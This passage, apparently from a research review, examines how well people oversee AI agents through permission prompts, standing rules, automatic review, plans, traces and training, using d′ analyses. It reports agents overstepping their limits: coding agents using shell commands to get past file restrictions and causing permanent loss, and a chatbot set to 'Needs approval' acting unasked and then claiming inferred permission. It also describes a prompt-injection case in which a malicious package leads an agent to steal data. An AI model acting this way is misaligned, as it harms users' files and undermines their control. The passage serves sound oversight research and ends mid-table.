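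The task also didn't change how most people saw their own supervision. Beforehand, they rated how closely they were usually involved when working with AI, from 1 (the AI works alone) to 5 (the human does everything that matters). Two researchers then rated what they actually did during the task. Seven of the 12 people with less expertise had claimed more involvement than they showed, and none had claimed less. After the session, only four of the 20 participants changed their own rating. The gap may be partly due to the question, which asked about people's usual work, while the task was new to many of them.

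Knowledge of the subject helped some people when they used it. The eight experts scored an average of 51% on questions about how their own model worked, compared with 22% for the others, but three of the eight scored zero after leaving nearly everything to the agent. One expert explained that in daily work "we just look at the summaries", but that an unfamiliar dataset called for a more manual start. He was hands-on in the experiment, which suggests that he chooses when to rely on the agent. Another said that he did not verify thousands of lines of code, and he worked the same way in the experiment. The study covered 20 people from one company in a single short session, so it can suggest such patterns but cannot show how common they are. It also compares people with different backgrounds instead of following anyone over time.

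### What changes over hundreds of sessions

The best field data come from Claude Code. Its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's economic research, which gives them plenty of time to learn or to grow careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%.

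Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic found that people with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. A plausible explanation is that beginners approve each step in advance and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

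Anthropic regards the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of accumulating trust, but notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from users learning to change the settings to suit their preferences. Users who had bad experiences may also have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if no individual had changed.

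The increase in interruptions is also smaller than it looks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners, and even that may overstate the difference. If experienced users' turns averaged ten actions and beginners' turns five, then interrupting 9% and 5% of turns would come to 0.9 interruptions per 100 actions for experienced users and 1.0 for beginners. The interruption rate also excludes actions that people refuse when the agent asks permission. Claude Code's users as a whole reject about 3% of requests, so a turn with five independent requests would have a 14% chance of at least one refusal. A user who switched to automatic approval would no longer make those refusals and, on Anthropic's figures, would interrupt only about four more turns in every 100, so she could be stopping the agent less often than before even though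 her interruption rate had nearly doubled.

Neither figure separates good interventions from bad ones. Suppose two experienced users each interrupt 9 turns in 100, and 10 of the 100 contain a harmful step. The first user stops 6 of the 10 harmful turns and 3 of the 90 harmless ones, for a d′ of about 2.1. The second stops 1 harmful turn and 8 harmless ones, perhaps because she keeps changing her mind, and her d′ is close to zero. They would look identical in Anthropic's data, even though the first user has become selective and the second has become careless. Anthropic could tell them apart only by judging a sample of the turns that users let through as well as the ones they stopped.

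Anthropic suspects that most users are still too cautious. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They didn't jump in length with each new model, which suggests that people were gradually granting freedom that existing models could already handle. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic compared these times with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

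That comparison doesn't show that users should have given their agents more autonomy sooner. As Anthropic points out, METR's five hours measure how long the task would take a human, not how long the agent runs. The estimate is also for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. A user whose agent fails at half of its long tasks has good reason to give it shorter ones or check on it while it works. Newer models will have changed those odds, but she won't know by how much.

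Experienced users may well be more selective in responding to problems they can see, such as a command aimed at the wrong folder or a plan that has drifted from the request. They have seen more of these problems, and being able to stop a run halfway gives them a reason to check on it occasionally. But users interrupt only when something looks odd. If an agent follows a stranger's hidden instruction and reports a normal result, nothing looks odd, so users don't learn about this kind of failure even after 750 sessions.

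## Do permission prompts and standing rules stop unwanted actions?

Permission prompts stop some unwanted actions, but the share varied widely between two experiments. Software testers in the larger one stopped fewer than one in seven, while people from outside the software industry in the smaller one stopped three in five. The smaller experiment also tested standing rules, which users set in advance to allow or forbid a kind of action. These let more unwanted actions through than prompts did. Most participants had written rules requiring the agent to ask first, and they usually agreed when it did.

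### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In the larger experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

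Testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check is a second AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding a tester behind it would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

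Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's block rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, and practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that time and fatigue affect how closely they watch their agents. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared in the session. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

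Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d′, and the decline is hard to interpret. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early on and 0.5% later. Their d′ would be about 0.93 at both points, so they would have become readier to approve everything but could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones as well as before. If they refused 3% throughout, their d′ would have dropped from 0.93 to about 0.24, as it might if they had almost stopped reading.

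The company published these results to justify making automatic review the default in its own product. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, so they had little reason to read carefully, and people may do better on their own computers. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

### Approvals and permanent permissions in ordinary use

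In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. If the company counted them the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Agents may have proposed fewer bad actions, or users may have read less carefully. Users still rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they had not become unwilling to say no in general.

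Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to run a program) without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt switched off. Some of the rules permit far more than they seem to. If a developer allows every command that starts Python, a programming language, the agent can run any Python program, including one that deletes her files. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing all shell commands, and its automatic review disregards them.

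Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was comparable in severity to deleting rows from a production database. With automatic review, the share was 2.4%. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own review mode. If developers keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, the difference may come from the projects rather than the type of review.

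### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Yan tested prompts and standing rules on 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant for one simulated day as it sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a ride to the airport and finished planning a trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and seven were overreach. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35".

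The assistant asked 34 participants to approve or block every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94.1% of the required actions, for a d′ of about 1.8. One doubtful example of overreach was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Thirty of the 34 approved it, and they may have been glad of the help. Without that item, participants blocked 68% of the overreach.

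Another 35 participants first set four rules, which covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each rule, they chose whether to allow the assistant to act automatically, make it ask first or never let it act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The table compares how often the two groups approved overreach when the assistant asked.

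| Overreach action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |
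| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The rule-writers blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions (about 40%), though they felt as much in control as the other participants. Overly generous rules explain little of this, because only 15 of the 148 unblocked actions ran automatically under "allow". The rule-writers approved the other 133 themselves.

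The difference in the table may come partly from who was asked. Participants who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the strictest people are missing from the right-hand column. But that cannot explain the whole result, because the 40% figure includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, since the rule-writers answered fewer prompts (10.9 on average, against 18). Yan suggests that people may want to decide case by case and be unwilling to commit to a general answer in advance.

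Some participants approved kinds of actions they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone about similar actions in general terms. The rule-writers later received prompts about 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. This resembles nominal awareness, but a person can reasonably object to a general idea and accept a particular case, and Yan did not ask for their reasons.

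The rule-writers seem to have been more permissive without being much worse at telling overreach from required actions. Among participants Yan assigned at random, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people asked about every action, but let through 3.8 points more of the required actions. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was roughly 1.6, compared with 1.8 for people asked about every action, though this rests on only 16 rule-writers. The other 19 were not randomly assigned, because Yan recruited them later, only for the rules group, to even out the numbers. The main result was similar in the randomly assigned part of the sample. Yan worked alone and without institutional funding.

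For the remaining 44 participants, an AI model reviewed the actions first. It let eight required actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Participants then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked those ten actions instead of referring them, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the airport ride and two other required actions.

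A real rule would also need software to work out which category an action belongs to, whereas Yan's experiment fixed the categories in advance. In a separate test of a model that sorted tools by their names and descriptions, a simulated "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Why did Yan's participants stop so many more actions?

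People in Yan's experiment who had to approve everything stopped more than four times the share of bad actions that Anthropic's testers did, but the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants asked about everything |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt showed | A shell command | A description in ordinary words |
| Bad actions | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in long sessions | 18 |
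| Purpose, as participants understood it | A coding study | Supervising an assistant |
| Bad actions stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

No experiment has isolated any of these differences, so the explanations below are hypotheses. One is that some prompts were easier to understand. A person who reads "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" knows what she would lose, while a shell command can be hard to interpret even for a programmer. But Anthropic describes its planted command as clearly dangerous, and the testers were professionals, so it is doubtful that most of them failed to understand it.

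Another possible reason is that the testers met only one dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones. Research has found that people searching for a target, such as a weapon in X-rayed luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made searchers four times as likely to miss a target. The effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security officers.

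*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, explains that d′ changes little when targets are rare. People demand more evidence before they say that a target is present, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. In some studies, rarity alone raised the share of targets missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. An equally large shift in the evidence people demand, with d′ unchanged, would lower a catch rate of 60% to between about 22% and 30%. The prevalence effect could therefore explain much of the gap between the two experiments, if it works the same way for permission prompts.

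The prevalence effect may not apply to permission prompts. It tends to be stronger when people find out after each item whether they were right, and in some tasks it appears only then. Permission prompts seldom give such feedback, although a user may assume she was right to approve an action if the session then continues normally. Yan's groups don't show the expected pattern either. People asked about everything refused overreach most often, even though it made up only 39% of their prompts, compared with about half for the rule-writers and 70% for people whose prompts a model had selected. However, overreach was common in all three groups, and the prevalence effect concerns much rarer events.

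Researchers also disagree about the cause of the prevalence effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people disengage from the task when targets are rare, which would make the effect similar to approval fatigue. The two are hard to separate in Anthropic's data, because a tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts had more reason to be tired and to expect the next one to be harmless.

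If people miss unwanted actions because they are rare, a second human reviewer may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who work with the same low rate of bad items can all err in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel out. Making people more alert is also difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only one, occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, and it also produced more false alarms.

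Session length probably matters less. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, so long sessions could explain the fall to 5%, but not most of the difference from Yan's 59.6%.

Yan's participants also had two advantages that the testers lacked. Supervising the assistant was their only task, and people in Parasuraman's flight simulations caught failures far better when they had nothing else to do. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about whether an assistant should do things such as delete an old record or read private messages without being asked, which practically told them what to look for. For both reasons, 59.6% is probably higher than such prompts would achieve in daily use.

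### When the prompt does not show the damage

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. They judged that 158 described confirmed harm and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the action would do (six reports had both problems). Users in these reports therefore more often received no prompt than misjudged one.

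Both long and short permission prompts can fail to show users clearly what they are approving. When a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the change and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command in future, so the user could have created a standing rule with one click while approving a one-word change. A prompt to run a project's setup file is a few words long, but it doesn't show what the file contains.

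A refusal or a restriction may not stop an agent either. In 77 reports, agents could use shell commands to get around restrictions on their other tools, such as to read a file the user had put off limits. Zhong and colleagues found permanent loss in 40% of the cases where they could tell whether the damage was reversible. Of the users whose reaction was known, 83% noticed the harm at once. These counts cannot show how often prompts fail, because a user who reads a prompt and stops a bad action has little reason to write about it in public.

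The same prompts can mislead automatic reviewers. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans and rebuilds a project. A separate file defines what "clean" means, so the command deletes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. A person or model that judges only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

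To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote an important file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, to measure false alarms. With six existing approval systems, harm occurred in 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers' own system first ran each command in an isolated environment and showed a reviewing model what had changed. If the model rejected the changes, the system undid them. This system allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless twins. The six existing systems included Claude Code's automatic review, but with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its result does not measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

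Willison raised a similar problem when Anthropic announced its new default. He imagined a malicious software package that tells the agent to download model files before running tests, when the download steals data. He could not see how any version of automatic review would catch it. He accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work, but he would rather limit what an agent can reach than rely on automatic review.

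In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automatic check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action themselves, but the testers' results suggest that few people stay that careful for long.

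Zhong and colleagues suggest making more actions reversible, so that a wrong approval does less harm. Their file system keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. This works for deleted and overwritten files, but it cannot undo a password leak.

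### Rules that users can set and revise

Better standing rules might settle more decisions in advance, but current products give users little help with them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave decisions to an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or adjust.

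Even explicit settings did not always work as labelled. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled. Both products may have changed since. Michael and Roesner argue that frequent prompts can create the appearance of control while users' actual control shrinks. This fits Yan's finding that people who wrote rules rated their own control highly.

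Users also need to be able to revise or withdraw permissions, but only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let them. Commercial agents did better, but Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder. A user whose rule proved too broad would have to change her computer's settings or remove the program.

Software could also write the rules by learning from people's choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an agent should share in various situations, and built a system that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy. But participants often granted more or less access than was appropriate. A system trained on such choices will repeat their errors, and one trained on the answers of the people who wrote rules in Yan's study would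 learn to approve most overreach.

### What each of the four views can claim

These results support the automation view most. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, and they caught almost nothing that the automatic check had missed. The model in Yan's experiment flagged every overreach action before people approved nearly half of them. But neither result shows that software can replace the user's judgement about what she wanted. Anthropic's check misses dangerous actions mainly because it misjudges what the user wanted, and Yan's model flagged all the overreach only by also questioning three actions that the user had requested.

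The gap between the two experiments is only weak evidence for the interface view, because they differed in more than wording. Zhong and colleagues give the view firmer support by showing how prompts can hide an action's effects. But 40% of the overreach still got through in Yan's experiment when the wording was clear, and letting people write their own rules made protection worse. Displaying an action's effects would help most where the command looks harmless, but none of these studies tested such a display on people.

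The cost-benefit view can explain why developers switch prompts off. Yan's participants spent about 7.9 seconds on each prompt. Suppose a developer reads at that pace and one prompt in 5,000 is dangerous. If she catches 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, as the testers did, she spends about 81 hours reading for each one she stops. If she catches 59.6%, she spends about 18 hours. At the testers' catch rate, reading every prompt is worth her time only if a single mistake would lose her more than two working weeks. But the true rate of dangerous prompts is unknown, and some of the people in the damage reports lost work or documents that no amount of time could restore.

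The mental-model view has the least evidence behind it, because neither experiment varied what people knew about agents. Yan's participants could read exactly what the assistant was going to do, and Anthropic's testers saw an obviously dangerous command, so neither group needed to understand how agents fail. Understanding may matter more when people write standing rules. A developer who knew that permission to run Python lets an agent run almost anything might be slower to grant it.

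## Do plans, activity traces and confidence cues improve checking?

Most of the displays researchers have tried make checking faster or make people more confident in their verdicts, but few have clearly made people better at telling an agent's good work from its bad work. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but the plans they reject aren't necessarily the bad ones.

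### Plans that look right

A plan lets the user correct an agent before it acts, when mistakes are easiest to correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge these plans. In a simulated environment, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. The agent, which ran on the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action. About half of the participants could edit the plan, and about half could approve or correct each action. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

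Three of the six plans were flawed. In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into a single step. Each step becomes one action, as a tutorial had explained, so the agent would make only one of the exchanges. When people could not edit the plan, the task failed every time, yet 84% of them trusted the plan.

Across all six tasks, people who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the sound ones. Their measured ability to tell the two apart was therefore roughly zero (d′ ≈ 0), but the scoring makes their judgement look worse than it was. Participants predicted the outcome, and the researchers scored those predictions against an expert rating of the plan. The credit card plan was rated flawed, although the agent working alone still completed that task correctly 78% of the time. The plan for a trip to Japan was rated sound,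 but the agent alone got that task right only 6% of the time, mostly because it chose an itinerary that did not match the request, an error nobody could have predicted from the plan.

Editing the plan raised the success rate from 0% to 12% in the currency task, but lowered it from 92% to 78% in the alarm task, where the original plan was sound. Correcting actions as they happened worked better for the trip to Japan, where success rose from about 5% to 23%. Both kinds of involvement made people less confident and increased their mental effort, but neither made their trust more accurate overall.

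He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what the user had asked for. Current models write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so there are fewer flaws to find, but those that remain are probably harder to notice.

### Checks during the task

Most agent products leave checking until the end of the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself". When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the history to find the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. The researchers therefore wrote a program that schedules checks where they should save the most time.

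Their shopping task had eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each one right. The chance of a mistake in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875⁴, or about 41%. In those cases, a check after step four saves the agent from spending another 80 seconds building on the mistake. The average saving is about 33 seconds, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. The full calculation also includes the time to find the mistake and redo the work.

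In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent, sometimes with scheduled checks along the way and sometimes with one check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Almost all of the benefit came from tasks where the agent made a mistake early, which took about 29% less time with scheduled checks. Tasks with a mistake in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with a late mistake took 4.5% longer. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people only had to consider the most recent steps.

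The evidence that these checks reduce errors is weaker. In the study, 81% of participants agreed that the checks reduced errors, but this measures opinion rather than mistakes caught. The scheduling program is also based on the assumption that a person who checks will notice any mistake. If she noticed only 39% of mistakes, the rate at which programmers fixed silent faults, the check in the shopping example would save about 13 seconds instead of 33. Six of each participant's seven runs also contained a mistake, so participants had far more reason to look closely than the user of an agent that usually succeeds.

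### Activity traces

An activity trace should let the user find out where a result came from. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of traces with 12 people each. In the first, people missed several of Magentic-UI's mistakes and found its ordinary log repetitive. In the second, the researchers tested three shorter summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

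People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so we can't tell from these figures which was best. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that the steps "seem logical". Like the people who trusted the currency plan, they had judged the agent's general approach and missed a fault in the details.

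For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a full interface. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click through to the relevant part of the log and a highlighted screenshot. The 12 people who judged finished answers with the ordinary log also judged four answers each with this interface, and half of those answers were again wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

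| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface only because nobody rejected a right answer, compared with two such rejections with the other interface. People also found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

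The change in confidence is more troubling. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so a user who looked again when unsure would have been more likely to recheck a wrong answer than a right one. With the new interface, people were equally sure in both cases.

The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. A participant could work through the entire checklist and check only whether the agent's report was consistent with itself.

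### Evidence the user can open

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gave people the web pages behind an agent's answer instead of a description of them. In 96 recorded tasks, an agent visited an average of 5.2 pages per task, of which only 2.2 mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out those pages, then reopens them live with the agent's searches and filters in place and the relevant parts marked in red. If the agent looked for a flat in Highland Park when the user wanted one in Detroit, the user can see the wrong place in the search box and change it there.

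Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and ordinary links to the sources for the other four. They could consult the agent's log throughout, and they had to submit the correct answer themselves, which is harder than just rejecting a wrong one.

In a study of 14 people, participants submitted the correct answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. These differences could easily be due to chance, but a study this small could also have missed a substantial benefit. HANSEL more clearly reduced the average time for correctly completed tasks, from 168 to 130 seconds, and raised confidence from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants checked only that the agent did what they expected, not whether those actions were right.

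HANSEL chose pages fairly accurately. Human annotators agreed with about 80% of its choices, and it found 86% of the pages they considered necessary. But it can choose only from pages the agent opened, so it won't show the user a cheaper flat on a site the agent never visited. A participant in the second study of traces had made the same complaint about citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through".

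Faster checking is useful even if people catch no more errors. HANSEL's figures would imply that a check catches the same share of failures in 22% less time, so it would be worth making even when expected losses are 22% smaller. Users could therefore check more of an agent's work, but they would lose that benefit if the extra confidence persuaded them to check less.

### Confidence and reliability cues

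A confidence cue is meant to show the user which actions to check, so it has to differ between good and bad ones. A label of "95% sure" on every action would not help her choose. Suppose an agent gets five of 100 actions wrong. If it marks ten actions as doubtful and four of the errors are among them, the user can find those four by checking just the ten. If it marks ten at random, she will find half an error on average, and may wrongly feel safe about the other 90.

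Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes cues that depend on the kind of task. They are based on Chatbot Arena, a collection of questions that two models have each answered and for which a person has chosen the better answer. Gu sorts the questions into 30 types and calculates two figures for each:

win rate = comparisons the model won ÷ comparisons it took part in

tie rate = comparisons that ended in a tie ÷ all comparisons

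Before delegating, a user would see how the system had classified her request and could correct the classification. The system would then choose the model with the highest win rate for that type of request and tell her why. If the tie rate were high, the system would add a safeguard, such as asking a clarifying question or having a second model review the first one's work.

Neither the win rate nor the tie rate measures whether an answer was correct. People may prefer a fluent but wrong answer, and if both models invent a hotel, one of them can still win. Users could easily mistake a 70% win rate for a 70% chance of being right. Two models may also tie because both did an easy job well, and the system would then add safeguards where they are least needed. Gu acknowledges that the tie rate is not a true measure of difficulty.

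Gu found that knowing the type of task helps predict which model people will prefer, but did not test the cues on users. The comparisons are also between answers to single questions, whereas an agent can give a good answer and then click the wrong button. A record of how often a particular agent had got similar bookings wrong would be more relevant, as long as someone updated it whenever the model changed.

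Even an accurate confidence cue may not improve decisions. He and colleagues cite earlier research with AI predictions of varying confidence, which concluded that "trust calibration alone is not sufficient" to improve decisions. A user who learns that her agent is unsure about a medication dose has good reason to worry, but if she doesn't know the right dose herself, she still needs somewhere to look it up.

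### Questions that make people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people reason about the work before they can accept it. It began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with techniques such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on an AI's suggestions more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

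That research concerned single recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans written by a language model. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and matching drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or tidying meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

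One group answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, with a false option among the choices. A second group considered what would happen if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit and may have done harm. People rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, though, so a company that chose between the designs by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

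People who answered the questions about assumptions were also more likely than the fourth group to change their minds about whether the work was ready to use. The effect was small, and changing their minds did not necessarily make their judgments more accurate. Lower overreliance doesn't necessarily show better judgment either, because overreliance also falls when people simply reject more work.

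Dropouts may have affected the comparison too. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group asked about assumptions. If the least patient people left, those who remained may already have been more careful. The extra work does not seem to explain the difference in completion, since 59 people finished in the group that did both exercises.

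The result still suggests that the content of an interruption matters. The alert in the HAT-Lab experiment warned people that something might be wrong, while a question about assumptions points them to a specific claim they can check against the task.

### Why easy access to evidence is sometimes not enough

Across these results, a display seems to improve judgement when it makes the decisive evidence easy to inspect. This also fits the earlier finding that people overrely more on AI when its explanations are hard to use.

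The best support comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), in which 125 students each judged ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students read the solutions as ordinary text. Others saw them as diagrams, simple code or highlighted steps, with the numbers from the question beside them in matching colours. Students who read the text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 85.6% for those who saw the diagrams.

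Accuracy is a poor measure here because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked all of them wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group did. But students also had to identify the step containing the error, which they couldn't do just by assuming every solution was wrong. They named the right step in 66.1% of faulty solutions with text and 85.2% with the diagram. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the step and time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three. In its separate comparisons between displays, students still did better with the interactive ones on accuracy and finding the step.

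The currency plan fits the condition less well. The evidence was a single step on the screen, and the tutorial had explained the rule that made it a mistake, yet most people trusted the plan. Unlike the students, who already knew how to tell whether a sum was wrong, the people reviewing the plan had to remember and apply a rule they had just learned. Evidence that is easy to check therefore helps only if the user can recognise the mistake in it.

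Magentic-UI's ticks were even easier to inspect, but they did not settle whether the agent was right because they repeated its own claims. HANSEL avoided this problem by showing the actual pages, yet its users still failed to correct 9 of the 28 wrong answers. Users in the mathematics experiment had everything they needed to judge the solution on the screen, whereas on the web the decisive fact may be on a page that the agent never opened.

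Showing the user's request next to each proposed action might expose overreach, much as the coloured figures exposed bad arithmetic. None of these experiments included an attack, and reopening a page, as HANSEL does, would not reveal an instruction hidden in it.

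## Does training change behaviour or only awareness?

Short courses can teach people about AI and change what they do over the next few days. Nobody knows whether training makes people better at supervising agents, because no published trial seems to have taught people this skill and then tested their behaviour weeks later. The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots, a writing assistant and fake phishing emails.

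A course for users of agents could have four results. Users may know more, which a quiz can measure. They may say they will be more careful, as many HAT-Lab participants did after noticing a simulated attack. They may stop more of the agent's actions, good and bad alike. Or they may get better at telling its bad actions from its good ones, which is the only one of these results that raises d′.

### Two short courses that changed behaviour

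In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and go wrong. The pupils practised judging whether a prompt suited its purpose, whether the answer was good enough and whether to ask again. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt that they could use or replace. In three of the prompts, the researchers had left out information the chatbot needed.

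The results cover 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not. The d′ values are calculated from the published shares.

| | Poor prompts rejected | Good prompts rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.62 |
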